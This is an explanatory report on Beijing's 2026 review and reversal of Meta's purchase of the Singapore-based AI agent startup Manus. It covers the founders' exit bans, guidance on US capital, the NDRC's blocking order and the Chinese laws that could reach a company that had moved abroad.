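In March the NDRC summoned Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao to a meeting in Beijing, the Financial Times reported on 25 March. Officials questioned them about possible violations of foreign direct investment rules, according to Bloomberg's *China Restricts Manus Founders From Leaving China, FT Says* (2026). After the meeting, officials told the two men they could not leave the country while the review continued, an order known as an exit ban. Reuters' *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country* (2026) noted that they could still travel within China.

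The questions suggest that the review's focus had changed. In January the commerce ministry had cited the laws on exports and on Chinese investment abroad. By March, if the Financial Times' sources were right, the NDRC was asking whether Meta's purchase had broken the rules on foreign investment in China. To apply those rules, officials would have to treat Manus as a Chinese business even though a Singapore company ran it. The NDRC houses the office that reviews foreign investment for security, which would explain why the NDRC, rather than the commerce ministry, held the meeting.

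The exit bans gave Beijing leverage it otherwise lacked. China already blocks Facebook and Instagram, so officials had few Meta services left to threaten. Manus had closed its Chinese offices, and its investors had been paid. But Xiao and Ji were Chinese citizens, and once they were in Beijing, the government could separate them from the company they ran in Singapore.

All of this came from unnamed sources. Three people told the Financial Times about the summons, and two of them about the exit bans, according to Asia Business Daily's *China Pressures 'Second DeepSeek' Manus After Meta Acquisition*. The Washington Post published its own report on the bans the same day. When asked about the bans on 26 March, foreign ministry spokesman Lin Jian said he was not familiar with the matter and referred reporters to the relevant authorities, according to Caixin's *Meta’s Manus Deal Faces Scrutiny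 in China Over Tech Exports, Antitrust Concerns* (2026). The NDRC's April order confirmed that it was handling the case, which makes the account of the March meeting more credible.

The date of the bans is less certain. In Asia Times, the consultant Minghao Sun wrote that on 25 March officials barred the founders from leaving China, but that is the day the Financial Times published its report, which said only that the meeting took place "this month".

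### The positions of Meta and the ministry

The Standard's *China bars Manus co-founders from leaving country amid Meta deal review* reported that Meta maintained in March the transaction had complied fully with the law, while Manus was looking for lawyers and consultants to help resolve the matter. When Meta repeated its position in April, it referred to "applicable" laws without elaborating, so it could have meant that it had met China's requirements or that they did not apply to the purchase of a Singapore company.

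On 2 April, He Yadong of the commerce ministry said the government supported companies doing business and cooperating on technology across borders according to their needs, provided they complied with Chinese law and followed due procedures. This was close to the position he had given in January. Xinhua's *China's commerce ministry comments on Meta's acquisition of Manus* (2026) reports no finding about the sale.

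Sun read more into it, arguing that Beijing would let companies use Singapore as "a launch pad, but not as an exit ramp", and that it judged a technology's nationality by where engineers had developed it. He cited ByteDance as an example of what Beijing would accept, since it had expanded through Singapore while keeping its core operations and staff in China. Sun's interpretation fits how Beijing treated the two companies, but He Yadong had set out no such rule. Nor had he told founders who wanted to follow "due procedures" which approvals Manus should have sought.

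## Beijing's measures of April 2026 and the reported penalties for executives

After the commerce ministry's statement of 2 April, the Chinese government took no public action against the sale for more than three weeks. During that time the Financial Times reported that China's National Security Commission, which President Xi Jinping leads, had called the purchase a "conspiratorial" attempt to hollow out the country's technology base. According to the summary in OODA Loop's *Inside China’s probe of Meta’s ‘conspiratorial’ $2bn Manus deal*, the commission reached this view shortly after Meta announced the deal in December. If so, senior leaders already saw the sale as a security problem when the commerce ministry issued its mild statement on 8 January. The newspaper's two sources learned of the commission's opinion only afterwards. The report added that some officials worried that aggressive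 measures would frighten the technology industry.

### The guidance on American capital

On 24 April, Bloomberg's *China to curb US investment in tech companies after Meta deal* reported that the NDRC and other agencies had in recent weeks also told several other private Chinese technology firms to reject US capital in funding rounds unless the government explicitly approved it. One source said the NDRC had given this guidance to Moonshot AI, a Beijing company that develops large language models. Another said its Shanghai rival StepFun had received similar instructions.

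At the time, Moonshot wanted to raise up to $1 billion at a valuation of about $18 billion and was considering a stock exchange listing, while StepFun was considering a $500 million listing in Hong Kong. A Chinese company that wants to list abroad needs clearance from the securities regulator, so it has good reason to follow even informal advice from another part of the government.

Regulators did not want ByteDance to approve secondary share sales to US investors without government permission. In a secondary sale, an existing shareholder, such as an employee or an early fund, sells shares to someone else, and the company receives no money. ByteDance is rich enough that it may never need another funding round, so a limit on new fundraising alone would have had little effect on it.

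It is unclear whether anyone had informed ByteDance of the restrictions. Reuters first wrote that regulators had "told" the company about them, but later corrected this to say that regulators had "decided on" them.

The government published no rule. Bloomberg relied on unnamed sources, and neither the agencies nor the three companies responded to its questions. Bloomberg did not explain how a company could apply for approval or what would count as capital of US origin. The second omission is serious because American pension funds and endowments supplied much of the money that Chinese venture firms have invested over the past two decades, so a fund run by Chinese managers in Beijing may be investing American money.

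In May the NDRC denied some or all of the report. Asked at a press conference about the reported plan to have technology firms turn down US capital, its spokesperson Li Chao said, "We have never required Chinese tech firms not to accept foreign investment," according to Deng, in *Despite blocking Meta’s Manus deal, China says ‘door open’*. But Bloomberg had described a requirement to get approval for American money, which a government could impose without telling companies to refuse foreign investment in general. Li also said that foreign investments should not harm China's national security, which leaves room for such a requirement. The original report is probably right about Moonshot and StepFun, since it attributes the two cases to different people. It is unknown how many other companies received the guidance or whether it still applies.

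The guidance may have kept out less American money than the headlines implied. Moonshot and StepFun both train large models, so the US outbound investment rules probably already required American investors to notify the Treasury or barred them from investing. But the Chinese guidance could also apply to investments that the US rules allow, such as small passive stakes in funds.

### Red chips and Hong Kong listings

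China's securities regulator had already begun discouraging red chips from listing in Hong Kong. In March 2026 it publicly confirmed that it had asked some companies to dismantle their offshore structures before listing, either in comments on their filings or in informal "one-to-one guidance", according to the law firm Withers' *First public blocking of foreign acquisition on economic security ground* (2026). The regulator cited concerns about ownership transparency and regulatory risk. Its 2023 rules on overseas listings still allow red chips, but it reportedly cleared only one to list in Hong Kong in the first quarter of 2026, compared with about 20 in a similar period of 2025.

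The regulator prefers an H-share listing, in which a company incorporated on the mainland sells its own shares in Hong Kong. A red chip that wants to list this way must first move its ownership back to China, usually by having investors exchange their shares in the Cayman parent for shares in a mainland company. StepFun was doing something like this in April. Bloomberg reported that the company was closing its overseas entities and bringing its capital onshore, which could take months and lead to a large tax bill.

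Bloomberg saw the listing limits and the guidance on US capital as two responses to the same fear that Chinese technology was leaking abroad. The securities regulator gave different reasons for the listing limits and had started on them before the NDRC ruled on Manus. Even so, its policy makes the Manus route harder to follow. Once a company's ownership is back in China, a foreign buyer must acquire shares in a mainland company instead of the offshore parent, which is plainly a foreign investment under Chinese law.

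### The order of 27 April

On 27 April the NDRC announced that the Office of the Working Mechanism for the Security Review of Foreign Investment, which it houses, had prohibited the acquisition. *Beijing orders unwinding of Meta-Manus deal* (2026), by the research firm Trivium China, compares the office to the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign purchases of American companies.

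The announcement was a single sentence of 54 Chinese characters, according to the Bloomberg report in the Miami Herald. In the translation in *China blocks Meta's $2B acquisition of AI startup Manus* (Crellin, 2026), the NDRC said it would "prohibit foreign investment in Manus in accordance with laws and regulations" and required the parties to withdraw the transaction.

Other translations describe the object of the ban differently. Xinhua's *China announces decision ordering revocation of Manus acquisition deal* (2026) refers to "foreign investment in the Manus acquisition project", while Chambers' *Offshore shell, onshore roots*, which cites the NDRC's own notice, refers to "foreign acquisition of the Manus project". Chambers says the word "project" may show that officials were looking at more than the shares of one Singapore company. This reading is reasonable because the group also had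 companies in the Cayman Islands, Hong Kong and Beijing, but the office did not list the companies, technology, data or staff it considered part of the project.

The office also did not name Meta, as the Associated Press noted in *China blocks Meta from acquiring AI startup Manus* (2026), and it gave no reasons. When reporters asked the foreign ministry the next day, spokesman Lin Jian said that the government reviewed foreign investment in accordance with the law, and he referred them to "the competent Chinese authorities", according to Zhao's *China's Foreign Ministry replies on Manus case* (2026).

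Every explanation of the decision therefore comes from inference or an unnamed source. The report in the Miami Herald said that Beijing was particularly annoyed by how quickly Meta completed the purchase. Withers lists three legal "red lines" that commentators consider decisive, concerning technology exports, data exports and the failure to submit the deal for security review. The office confirmed none of them. Trivium China wrote that the announcement also did not make clear how Beijing claimed jurisdiction over a company in Singapore.

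The parties could not appeal. According to Chambers, Chinese law makes a security review decision final and rules out both an administrative challenge and a lawsuit.

The Associated Press called the decision unexpected. In March, one of the Financial Times' sources had described undoing the whole purchase as an "extreme outcome" that would be "messy", according to eWeek's *Manus Founders Blocked From Leaving China Over $2B Meta Acquisition*. Chambers doubts that the order surprised the companies. The review procedure allows them to explain themselves, change their plans or accept conditions, so a ban usually means that such talks have failed. The NDRC questioned the founders in March but has not disclosed whether it discussed conditions with Meta.

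Withers describes the decision as the first time China had publicly blocked a foreign acquisition under the security review rules that took effect in 2021. In *The Meta-Manus deal* (2026), Zhou, a lawyer at the Beijing firm JunHe, says more narrowly that it was probably the first publicly reported ban of its kind in AI. Both claims leave open the possibility that companies quietly dropped other deals after talking to officials. *China blocks Meta’s $2bn purchase of AI group Manus* (2026), a Financial Times article carried in The Irish Times, compares the case with the sale of 43 ports by the Hong Kong company CK Hutchison to a group of investors backed by BlackRock. The Chinese authorities pushed for the ports' buyers to include a Chinese company, but banned the Manus purchase outright.

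After the inquiry led to a ban, Meta repeated its March position that the purchase was lawful and said it expected "an appropriate resolution to the inquiry". Manus did not respond to the Associated Press, and its website still described the company as part of Meta.

### What the companies had to undo

The published sentence required the parties to cancel the deal but did not specify how. Officials evidently gave the companies more detail in private. A person familiar with the matter told the Financial Times that Beijing wanted a complete reversal, in which the parties would have to return the money and re-register the company's ownership, and Meta would have to stop using Manus's algorithm. *Managing new employment groups; NDRC wants Manus deal unwound; US-China AI discussion* (Bishop, 2026), an issue of the newsletter Sinocism, quotes this account. The Wall Street Journal reported that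 Beijing had set a preliminary deadline of several weeks and also wanted Manus's Chinese assets restored to their original state, according to The Next Web's *Meta prepares to unwind its $2 billion Manus acquisition after China’s block*.

The demand about Chinese assets is hard to interpret. According to Chambers, the security review rules require the parties to a completed investment to restore the situation that existed before it. Just before Meta bought Manus, Manus was already based in Singapore and had almost no staff in China. On that reading, the order undid Meta's purchase but did not require Manus to move back to Beijing. To restore the situation of early 2025, before the engineers left, officials would have needed to demand much more, and nothing reported in April shows that they did.

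Some people doubted that Beijing expected the companies to carry out the order. A person briefed on the decision told the Financial Times that it was "pretty harsh" and meant to stop similar deals, but that a completed deal was hard to reverse in practice. The person thought Beijing mainly wanted to issue a warning and gain leverage before President Trump met Xi in May, The Irish Times reported. That may have been the motive, but Beijing did get the deal reversed. CNA's *AI firm Manus to resume 'independent' operations after China blocks Meta deal* (2026) reported that Manus announced in August that it would again operate independently.

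Trivium China could not tell what Beijing would do if the companies ignored the order. Bishop suggested that Beijing could target Meta's advertising revenue from Chinese companies with customers abroad, which he estimates at well over $10 billion a year, or its access to the Chinese suppliers it relies on heavily for its smart glasses. Meta therefore had more to lose in China than the blocking of Facebook and Instagram would suggest. Either measure would also have hurt Chinese exporters or manufacturers. Pressure on Manus's executives, who probably had family in China, would have done less harm to the Chinese economy.

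### The reported penalties

Reports that Beijing might punish Manus executives began before the order. In late March The Wall Street Journal reported in a subheading, reproduced in The Wire China's press digest, that Beijing was "weighing penalties for key figures at Manus". The subheading gave no names or specific penalties. The figures are most likely Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, because the article was mainly about the restriction on the company's leaders leaving China.

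The Journal described that restriction more mildly than the Financial Times had. According to Chambers, the Journal reported that officials had advised two executives not to leave for the time being, but that this was not a formal exit ban. Someone who has just been questioned by the NDRC is unlikely to ignore such advice.

It was never clear which penalties officials had in mind. The commerce ministry's April statement mentioned none, although it was answering a question about what measures China would take, according to the U.S.-Asia Law Institute's *This Week in Asian Law*. One of the Financial Times' sources had said in March that serious penalties for breaking the foreign investment rules were rare, eWeek reported. Withers explains that the security review rules set no specific penalty for failing to submit a deal for review, and that the most the review office can do is order the parties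 to restore the earlier situation.

To punish individuals, the authorities would therefore have had to rely on some other law. Foreign exchange rules are one possibility. Geopolitechs' *Is China’s technology export control really the only thing Manus should be worried about?* explains that fines under those rules can generally reach 30 percent of a transaction's value.

On 27 April the Financial Times reported that if the companies failed to undo the acquisition fully, Beijing could penalise Meta, limit its business connected with China and possibly bring criminal charges against individuals involved. The same unnamed person who had described the terms of the reversal told the newspaper this, but did not identify the individuals or the crime. Bishop treated the claim with some caution, writing that matters could get messy "if" the source was correct. Unlike the penalties the Journal had reported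 in March, these were a way to enforce the order, and they extended to Meta.

The Chinese authorities have not publicly announced a penalty for any Manus executive or for Meta since then. Chambers found, in an analysis covering events up to mid-August, that the security review was the only legal procedure the authorities had confirmed using. They had not publicly found that anyone broke the laws on technology exports, data transfers or investment abroad. Chinese tax and currency regulators can fine people without publicity, so the lack of an announcement does not rule out a private settlement.

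A criminal case looks unlikely. At the end of August, Quillette's *Reasons to Leave China* (2026), an opinion article, described the founders as preparing to return to Singapore, which they could hardly have done while facing charges. It said officials had kept them in China until the parties scrapped the deal. Being kept there was the only publicly known punishment for Xiao and Ji.

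## The Chinese laws that could reach a company already in Singapore

Meta, an American company, bought Manus, which ran from Singapore under a Cayman Islands parent. Beijing nevertheless undid the sale under rules meant for foreign investment inside China. It has not published its reasoning, so lawyers have had to reconstruct it.

The foreign investment security review is the only procedure the authorities have confirmed using. Chambers ranks the other laws that could apply by the strength of the evidence, putting those the commerce ministry listed in January 2026 above tax and foreign exchange rules. The tax and foreign exchange rules appear only in press reports, which a commission advising the US Congress repeated in February.

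### Foreign investment security review

The security review measures took effect on 18 January 2021 (UNCTAD's *Investment Laws Navigator* has an English translation). A foreign investor must report a deal to the review office before completing it if the target works in a sensitive field and the investor will gain actual control. The sensitive fields include "important information technology and Internet products and services" and "key technologies". The measures define neither term. An investor can have control without a majority of the shares if it can significantly influence the company's business decisions, staff, finances or technology.

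The office has 15 working days to decide whether a deal needs a review, 30 for a general review and another 60 for a special review, and it can extend the special review. The parties are not allowed to complete the deal during this time. Meta closed its purchase within weeks of opening talks, so it cannot have waited for a full review.

Under the measures, the office can prohibit a deal, and so require a completed one to be undone, only after the parties have reported it. If they have not, the office must first order them to report it, and can make them dispose of the shares or assets at that stage only if they refuse. Unless the office skipped a step, Meta or Manus probably filed a report in early 2026, although no filing is publicly known. The order came less than four months after the commerce ministry's January statement, which fits the timetable.

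The measures contain no fines, either in translation or in the official Chinese text, the commerce ministry's *外商投资安全审查办法* (2020). Besides ordering a disposal, the authorities can record three kinds of violation in the national credit system: failing to report a deal, giving false information and breaking the conditions of an approval. Other agencies can then penalise the offender as well. Zhou writes more broadly that failing to comply with a review decision can bring credit sanctions, but the text does not list defiance of an outright ban. In any case, China already blocks Meta's main services, so the company would have had little to fear from a bad credit record there.

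### Whether the review covers a purchase in Singapore

The measures apply to investment that foreigners make "directly or indirectly" within the territory of China, whether by starting a new project or company there, buying the shares or assets of a domestic company, or investing there by other means. A purchase in Singapore does not obviously fit any of these categories.

Beijing's simplest argument depends on which company Meta bought, and neither side has disclosed this. If Meta bought the Cayman parent, it indirectly bought Beijing Red Butterfly, which the group owned through Hong Kong, and possibly gained contractual control of Beijing Butterfly Effect. If it bought only the Singapore company, the argument fails. Meta's promise to wind down Monica.cn, the browser assistant that Beijing Butterfly Effect still ran, suggests that it had gained some control over the business in Beijing.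 The Chinese law firm Fangda Partners notes that it is unclear whether the measures cover deals between two foreign companies, but that a broad reading may include the purchase of a foreign company with a Chinese subsidiary.

Even if Meta did buy the Cayman parent, the Chinese companies had few staff left by then, and Monica.cn is hard to describe as a key technology. Officials presumably cared about the agent, so they needed an argument that also covered the business in Singapore.

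A Chinese disputes lawyer offers one explanation in an analysis published by Chambers. Engineers began developing Manus in China, and the product, technology and team stayed much the same when the headquarters moved. In the lawyer's view, the move and the sale were therefore parts of one continuous project that began in China. The sale gave an American company control of that project, and the review office could treat it as foreign investment in China because of the word "indirectly". The sale prompted the intervention, but China's claim to jurisdiction rests on the earlier work in Beijing and Wuhan.

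The word "indirectly" describes how a foreigner invests, but the investment must still be in China. An American who buys a Cayman company with a factory in Wuhan has invested indirectly in China. It is much less clear that an American who buys a Singapore company whose engineers used to work in Wuhan has done so. Chambers concedes that the order does not identify the legal link between Manus's Chinese origins and the review of foreign investment, and that it is hard to know in advance how much connection with China is enough.

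A second theory is that the technology should never have left China, so China never lost jurisdiction over it. *Beijing Pulls a New Lever* (Polk, 2026), a Trivium China newsletter, mentions this alongside the possibility that the original Manus company still had a presence in China. Other startups that closed everything in China before a sale would be protected only if jurisdiction depended on a remaining Chinese company, not on where the technology began. The second theory also requires an unlawful export, which no authority has found.

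Several law firms write as though Beijing had already settled the matter. Morgan Lewis' *The Manus Decision* (2026) describes a principle of "origin over domicile" and states that the NDRC considered where Manus's technology was developed, where its engineers gained their expertise and how the intellectual property left the original Chinese company. The published order contains none of this, so the firm is inferring it, though reasonably. The firm also makes Beijing's claim look more extreme than it was by mistakenly writing that the original Chinese company, Beijing Butterfly Effect, had been dissolved, when corporate records in January 2026 showed that it still existed.

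Where engineers gained their expertise is also too broad a test to use on its own. Many AI companies in California employ people who trained in China, and Beijing has not claimed a right to review the sale of those companies. A more workable test would be where a company wrote its first code and which Chinese company owned that code.

Zhou, who practises in Beijing, expects regulators to look at the substance of a business rather than where its holding company is registered. He compares the case with two failed bids that predate the 2021 measures: Coca-Cola's for the juice maker Huiyuan and the private equity firm Carlyle's for the machinery maker Xugong. These show that China has long been willing to stop foreign takeovers. They are little evidence of whether it has jurisdiction over a company that has already moved abroad, because both targets had their factories and customers in China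 when the bids came.

Other governments also intervene in deals between foreign companies. According to Chambers, the European Commission blocked the merger of two American companies, General Electric and Honeywell, in 2001. The Commission had authority over the deal because the companies met its published thresholds of more than €5 billion in combined worldwide turnover and more than €250 million each within the European Community. In 2020 the United States ordered ByteDance to sell TikTok's American business, three years after ByteDance bought the app Musical.ly. The United States could point to American users, data and operations. Manus, by contrast, had never launched in China, so Beijing had to rely much more on the company's past.

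The claim may also cause Chinese founders trouble with US officials. Morgan Lewis points out that if Beijing can still undo the sale of a company that has left China, those officials have a reason to treat the company as Chinese under the outbound investment rules.

### Technology export control

China's technology export rules could reach a company already in Singapore because they apply when technology leaves China. The State Council's 2001 regulations on technology imports and exports (*中华人民共和国技术进出口管理条例*) define an export as a transfer of technology out of the country through trade, investment or economic and technical cooperation. The definition covers patents, trade secrets, technical services and "other" transfers. It makes no exception for transfers within a corporate group, so an agreement transferring code from Beijing Butterfly Effect to the Singapore company in mid-2025 could count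 as an export, even without payment.

The rules are harder to apply to engineers who simply moved to Singapore. Forty people who take jobs abroad carry a great deal of knowledge with them, but the regulations do not list emigration as a form of transfer. Officials could argue that the company organised the move to transfer trade secrets. Their case would be stronger if they had the agreements or records of code being copied to servers abroad, neither of which is public.

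An export needs a licence only if the technology is on the restricted list. The entry lawyers cite most often, 086501X, covers information processing. It includes personalised recommendation, which the list calls information push services based on data analysis. The government added this in 2020, while Washington was pressing ByteDance to sell TikTok. The entry also covers AI interactive interfaces. According to the Chinese law firm Han Kun (2024), the 2023 revision limited that control to technology specially designed for Chinese and the languages of China's minorities, after companies and academics had commented on a broader draft.

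Neither part fits Manus well. A recommendation system uses data about people's behaviour to choose what to show them, whereas Manus carries out tasks that users give it. Its interface was for customers abroad, and the company had shelved the planned Chinese version.

Chinese lawyers have argued the opposite. Their views appear in the AI-generated digest attached to Caixin's *China Orders Reversal of Meta’s $2 Billion Manus Deal* (2026), so the wording may not be exactly theirs. Jason Jia of Zhong Lun pointed to personalised information push and to Manus's ability to learn users' preferences, though he acknowledged there would be problems of evidence. Zhan Kai of Yuanda Partners argued that some of Manus's own technology for understanding a user's intentions, planning, calling tools and remembering earlier work might match the list. He also argued that moving the code to Singapore could have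 been enough to involve the regulators.

Jia's point about preferences is Beijing's most promising argument, because an agent that remembers a user does analyse personal data to tailor its work. But officials would have to show that this feature existed before the engineers left China, since anything the team wrote later in Singapore was never exported from China. Zhan's list describes the valuable parts of an agent fairly well, but it doesn't show that the government had restricted them.

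On 15 July 2025, days after Manus cut off visitors from mainland China, the government updated its list of technologies prohibited or restricted from export. *Chinese Catalogue of Technologies Prohibited or Restricted from Export* (2025), a translation by Georgetown University's CSET, shows that the update added technologies for making lithium-ion batteries. Morgan Lewis finds no specific entry for AI agents, large language models or generative AI in the updated list. CISTEC's *現行版《中国輸出禁止・輸出制限技術リスト》* (2026), a Japanese translation of the list in force on 12 June 2026, still consists of the 2023 version with the July 2025 changes, so the government had not added AI agents more than six weeks after the order on Manus.

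Zhou still thinks the deal raised serious export control concerns, because Manus developed its algorithms and its way of coordinating several models largely in China. He adds that exporting these technologies would have needed approval only to the extent that they fall within the restricted categories, and he doesn't name a specific entry that covers them. He and Morgan Lewis therefore disagree partly about how officials think and partly about what those officials could prove.

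Morgan Lewis convincingly explains why Beijing chose the security review. The review office did not have to match Manus to an item on a list, and it could undo a completed purchase. The export rules do not provide for that, so a finding of illegal export would have punished the company that sent the technology out but left Meta as the owner.

The other laws on the ministry's January list look less useful. Data rules matter only if the companies sent "important data" or personal information out of China, according to Chambers. Zhou suspects that they did. Monica.cn had Chinese users, but Manus had almost none.

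### Fines under the Foreign Trade Law

China's legislature revised the Foreign Trade Law on 27 December 2025, two days before Meta announced its purchase of Manus, and the revision took effect on 1 March 2026. Xiong, in *The Great Escape That Wasn't*, wrote that the revision "dramatically increases penalties" and that violators now face fines of one to five times their illegal gains. The earlier version already had that multiplier, as the side-by-side comparison of the old and new texts in Wei's *Foreign Trade Law (Revision)* (2025) shows.

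| Matter | Law in force in 2025 | Law in force from 1 March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Unlicensed export of restricted technology, larger gains | 1 to 5 times illegal gains, if these reach RMB 10,000 | 1 to 5 times illegal gains, if these reach RMB 500,000 |
| The same, with smaller gains or none | RMB 10,000 to 50,000 | Up to RMB 500,000 (about $70,000) |
| Failure to register a contract exporting unrestricted technology | No penalty in this law | A warning, then up to RMB 50,000 for refusing to correct it |
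| Foreign companies that endanger China's security | No specific power in this law | The commerce ministry can restrict their trade with China |

In both versions, the authorities also confiscate the gains and can ban the offender from the relevant trade for one to three years. Both provide for prosecution if the conduct is a crime. The multiplier applies only where no other law or regulation sets a penalty.

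If officials found an unlicensed export and counted the whole $2 billion price as illegal gains, the fine would be between $2 billion and $10 billion, on top of confiscation. No authority has proposed such a fine, and the assumption behind it is weak, because the most likely exporter is Beijing Butterfly Effect, while the price went to the group's shareholders, several of them foreign funds. If the Beijing company had gained $10 million from the transfer, the fine would be $10 million to $50 million. If it had gained nothing, the maximum under the law in force at the time would have been RMB 50,000, or about $7,000. The fine depends almost entirely on whose gains officials count, and the Foreign Trade Law gives no method for calculating them.

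The revised law should not apply to the move or the sale, because both took place in 2025. Chinese legislation is generally not retroactive, and the Administrative Penalty Law requires officials to use the rules in force at the time of the violation unless later ones are more lenient. Officials could try to argue that a violation continued after 1 March 2026 because Meta was still building Manus's code into its services, although that code was moving to Meta from Singapore and had been exported from China months earlier. Which version applies matters less than Xiong's account suggests, because a large fine would be calculated the same way under either.

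The new power over foreign companies could have mattered more. The commerce ministry can now restrict the China-related trade of a foreign company that endangers the country's sovereignty, security or development interests, and can fine those who help it evade the restrictions. The ministry already had a similar power under its own 2020 rules, but the revision put it into a law. If Meta had defied the April order, it would have done so after the revision took effect, so the ministry would not have been applying the law retroactively. The ministry could then have tried to restrict Meta's advertising and supply business with China.

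### Circular 37 and the founders' shares

Circular 37 is a 2014 rule of the State Administration of Foreign Exchange, which controls the movement of money across China's borders. It lets Chinese residents set up an offshore company to raise money abroad and invest it back into a Chinese business, as long as they register. They must update the registration after any major change to the arrangement. According to Geopolitechs, this is the only recognised way for a Chinese resident to hold shares directly in an unlisted foreign company.

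The rule could apply to Xiao Hong and his partners as individuals, regardless of the nationality of the company they sold. Geopolitechs did not establish whether the founders had registered when they set up the Cayman structure. It argues that moving the whole company to Singapore required a new filing, and that they almost certainly did not make one because the authorities would probably have refused it. The founders' filings are not public, so this is informed guesswork.

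According to Geopolitechs, an individual who only failed to register can be fined up to RMB 50,000, about $7,000. If officials decide that an illegal foreign exchange transaction took place, the fine can generally reach 30 percent of the transaction's value, and more in serious cases. Geopolitechs adds that officials could impose this fine even if all the money stayed outside China.

A 30 percent fine on the whole $2 billion price would be $600 million. This figure is an illustration, not a reported penalty, and it overstates what the founders could owe because part of the price went to Benchmark and other funds, which are not Chinese resident individuals. Xiao's share of the Cayman company is unknown. If it was 28 percent, the same as his share of Beijing Butterfly Effect, he would have received $560 million, and a 30 percent fine on that would be $168 million.

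The same problem affects Geopolitechs' estimate that Manus's shareholders could in theory owe close to $1 billion in fines and tax. The estimate seems to add the 30 percent fine to China's 20 percent tax on individuals' gains from selling shares, and to apply both to the full price. For a holder of 28 percent, the fine and tax would total about $280 million. Officials could claim the tax even if a founder received the money through a holding company in a low-tax jurisdiction, provided they decided that the holding company had no reasonable business purpose.

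Past practice also makes a very large fine unlikely. Geopolitechs describes enforcement of Circular 37 as relatively light, and most cases have begun when a company tried to convert currency or bring money into China. Its doubts about collecting a fine from abroad were more convincing in January than later, because it assumed that the shareholders had left China for good and might have changed nationality. The founders were still Chinese citizens, and two of them were in Beijing by March.

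A foreign exchange case could have cost the founders much of their money, but it would still have left Meta owning Manus, contrary to what Beijing ordered in April.

### The outbound investment rules of July 2026

The commerce ministry's January statement also mentioned overseas investment. If Beijing Butterfly Effect gave the Singapore company money, technology or intellectual property in return for an interest in it, that could have counted as an overseas investment requiring approval or filing, as Chambers notes. The rules in force in 2025 carried light penalties. According to Geopolitechs' *The End of "Business Only" Overseas Expansion*, they relied largely on orders to correct violations and on limiting access to preferential policies.

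China's new outbound investment regulations, which took effect on 1 July 2026, fill several of the gaps that the Manus case exposed. Tracking People's Daily's *Breakdown & Analysis of China's New Outbound Investment Regulations* translates the main articles, which bar investors from transferring restricted technology abroad without permission by sending technical staff, organising people to work in another country, giving technical guidance across borders or arranging training. Under this wording, officials would no longer need to argue that moving a team of engineers can be an export. They would still need to show that the technology is restricted, and in June the list of restricted technologies had no entry for AI agents.

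Another article allows the government to review investments abroad for national security, along with any later "transfer or disposal" of the assets. Officials could therefore review the sale of a Singapore company without having to treat it as foreign investment in China. Investors who fail to get approval or make the required filing face a fine of 1 to 5 percent of the amount invested, or 5 to 10 percent if they refuse to correct the violation. Because the fine depends on the money put into the foreign company, not its later sale price, a startup that invested little in moving abroad would risk only a small fine.

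The regulations apply to companies, organisations and resident individuals within China. Founders who had emigrated before setting up a foreign company could argue that the regulations do not cover them. Xiao and his partners would have had difficulty making that argument, because the group already had foreign companies when they moved.

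## The warning to other startups and how they responded

In April 2026, after reports that officials were considering penalties for Manus executives, Beijing issued guidance against taking US capital without approval and ordered Manus's sale to Meta undone. Laila Khawaja, a research director at Gavekal, read these measures as a warning to other startups not to copy Manus's route out of China. Khawaja has studied Chinese companies since 2009 and led a series on the country's semiconductor industry, according to Gavekal's *Laila Khawaja*.

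Semafor's *Manus-Meta breakup could spell trouble for AI startups* (2026) argued that the order was less about Manus than about "the future Manuses". The law firm O'Melveny saw the order as a clear signal that a company cannot escape Chinese regulators by moving its headquarters if its core technology, founders or research came from China.

### Why one case could deter others

A founder thinking of moving abroad has to weigh the likely gain, such as a sale at an American price, against the chance that Beijing will intervene and the damage if it does. Before 2026, founders had little reason to think that chance was high. Beijing cannot monitor every startup, but it could raise every founder's estimate at once by undoing a sale they had all heard about. Manus suited this purpose because it was famous and other founders already treated its sale as a model.

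Blocking a sale does not deter much by itself. Investors valued Manus at $500 million in April 2025, and Meta paid about $2 billion for it. If a block only returned such a company to its earlier position, its founders would lose little by trying to sell, so a sale would be worth attempting even at poor odds. To deter them, Beijing has to leave them worse off than if they had stayed in China. If a sale had an even chance of being blocked, the loss from a block would have to be about as large as the $1.5 billion gain from selling.

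The authorities have not announced a fine on anyone at Manus, let alone one of that size. The exit bans were probably the stronger deterrent, because a founder cannot pay to lift a travel ban or share its burden with investors. But the bans worked only because Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao went to Beijing when the NDRC summoned them, so other founders may simply have learned not to go back.

### Evidence that Beijing feared imitators

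Officials seem to have worried from the start that other startups would copy Manus. eWeek's *Meta’s Manus Deal Tests China’s Rules on ‘Going to Sea’* reports that, early in the commerce ministry's review, a Financial Times source said the deal had drawn attention in Beijing because it could encourage other startups to move abroad and escape supervision at home. In January, RSIS (2026), a school of international studies in Singapore, discussed the investigation as a warning against cross-border transactions. Kam, who teaches there, writes that Beijing warned the founders of AI firms in March against transferring talent, but does not name the founders or the agency that warned them.

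After the order, state media came closer to an official explanation than the NDRC had. Geopolitechs' *China's Quasi-Official Readout on the Manus Case* summarises an interview by the state broadcaster CCTV with Zhou Mi, a researcher at an academy under the commerce ministry. Zhou said that if such practices went unchecked, more companies might follow, serving their own commercial interests at the possible expense of national development and security. Zhou also said the case was rare and had a strong signalling effect. This was one researcher's opinion, but state television probably would not have broadcast an explanation that the government disliked.

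### Other explanations for the measures

A Financial Times editorial, *Beijing's blunt message to its tech sector*, interpreted the message as telling entrepreneurs to keep their AI technology at home. Khawaja's reading is similar. The evidence fits an effort to keep the next company's technology from leaving better than an effort to recover Manus's own. As far as anyone has reported, the order did not require Manus to move back to China. In January, a Financial Times source said that people in Beijing did not widely regard the product as core technology. Vey-Sern Ling of the private bank Union Bancaire Privée told Bloomberg, in the report carried by the Miami Herald, that Manus "may not be a strategic or critical technology for now", but that a later startup might develop one and the case would serve as a warning.

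State media treated the product as more important. Shen Ziying, a Chinese lawyer who specialises in security reviews, told Yuyuantantian, a social media account affiliated with CCTV, that a general-purpose agent like Manus clearly counted as important information technology and key technology. But Shen was explaining why the review rules applied, and those rules define neither term. Officials' reported demand that Meta stop using Manus's algorithm is better evidence that they cared about the technology itself. They probably did not want Meta to have it, even if they had no urgent need to get it back.

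The timing of the order suggests that Beijing may also have wanted leverage over Washington. The order came weeks before President Trump was due to meet Xi Jinping, and the person briefed on the decision who spoke to the Financial Times mentioned both this motive and the wish to stop similar deals. Asia Society's *China 5* notes that the order also followed American sanctions on Hengli Petrochemical's refinery in Dalian over its purchases of Iranian oil.

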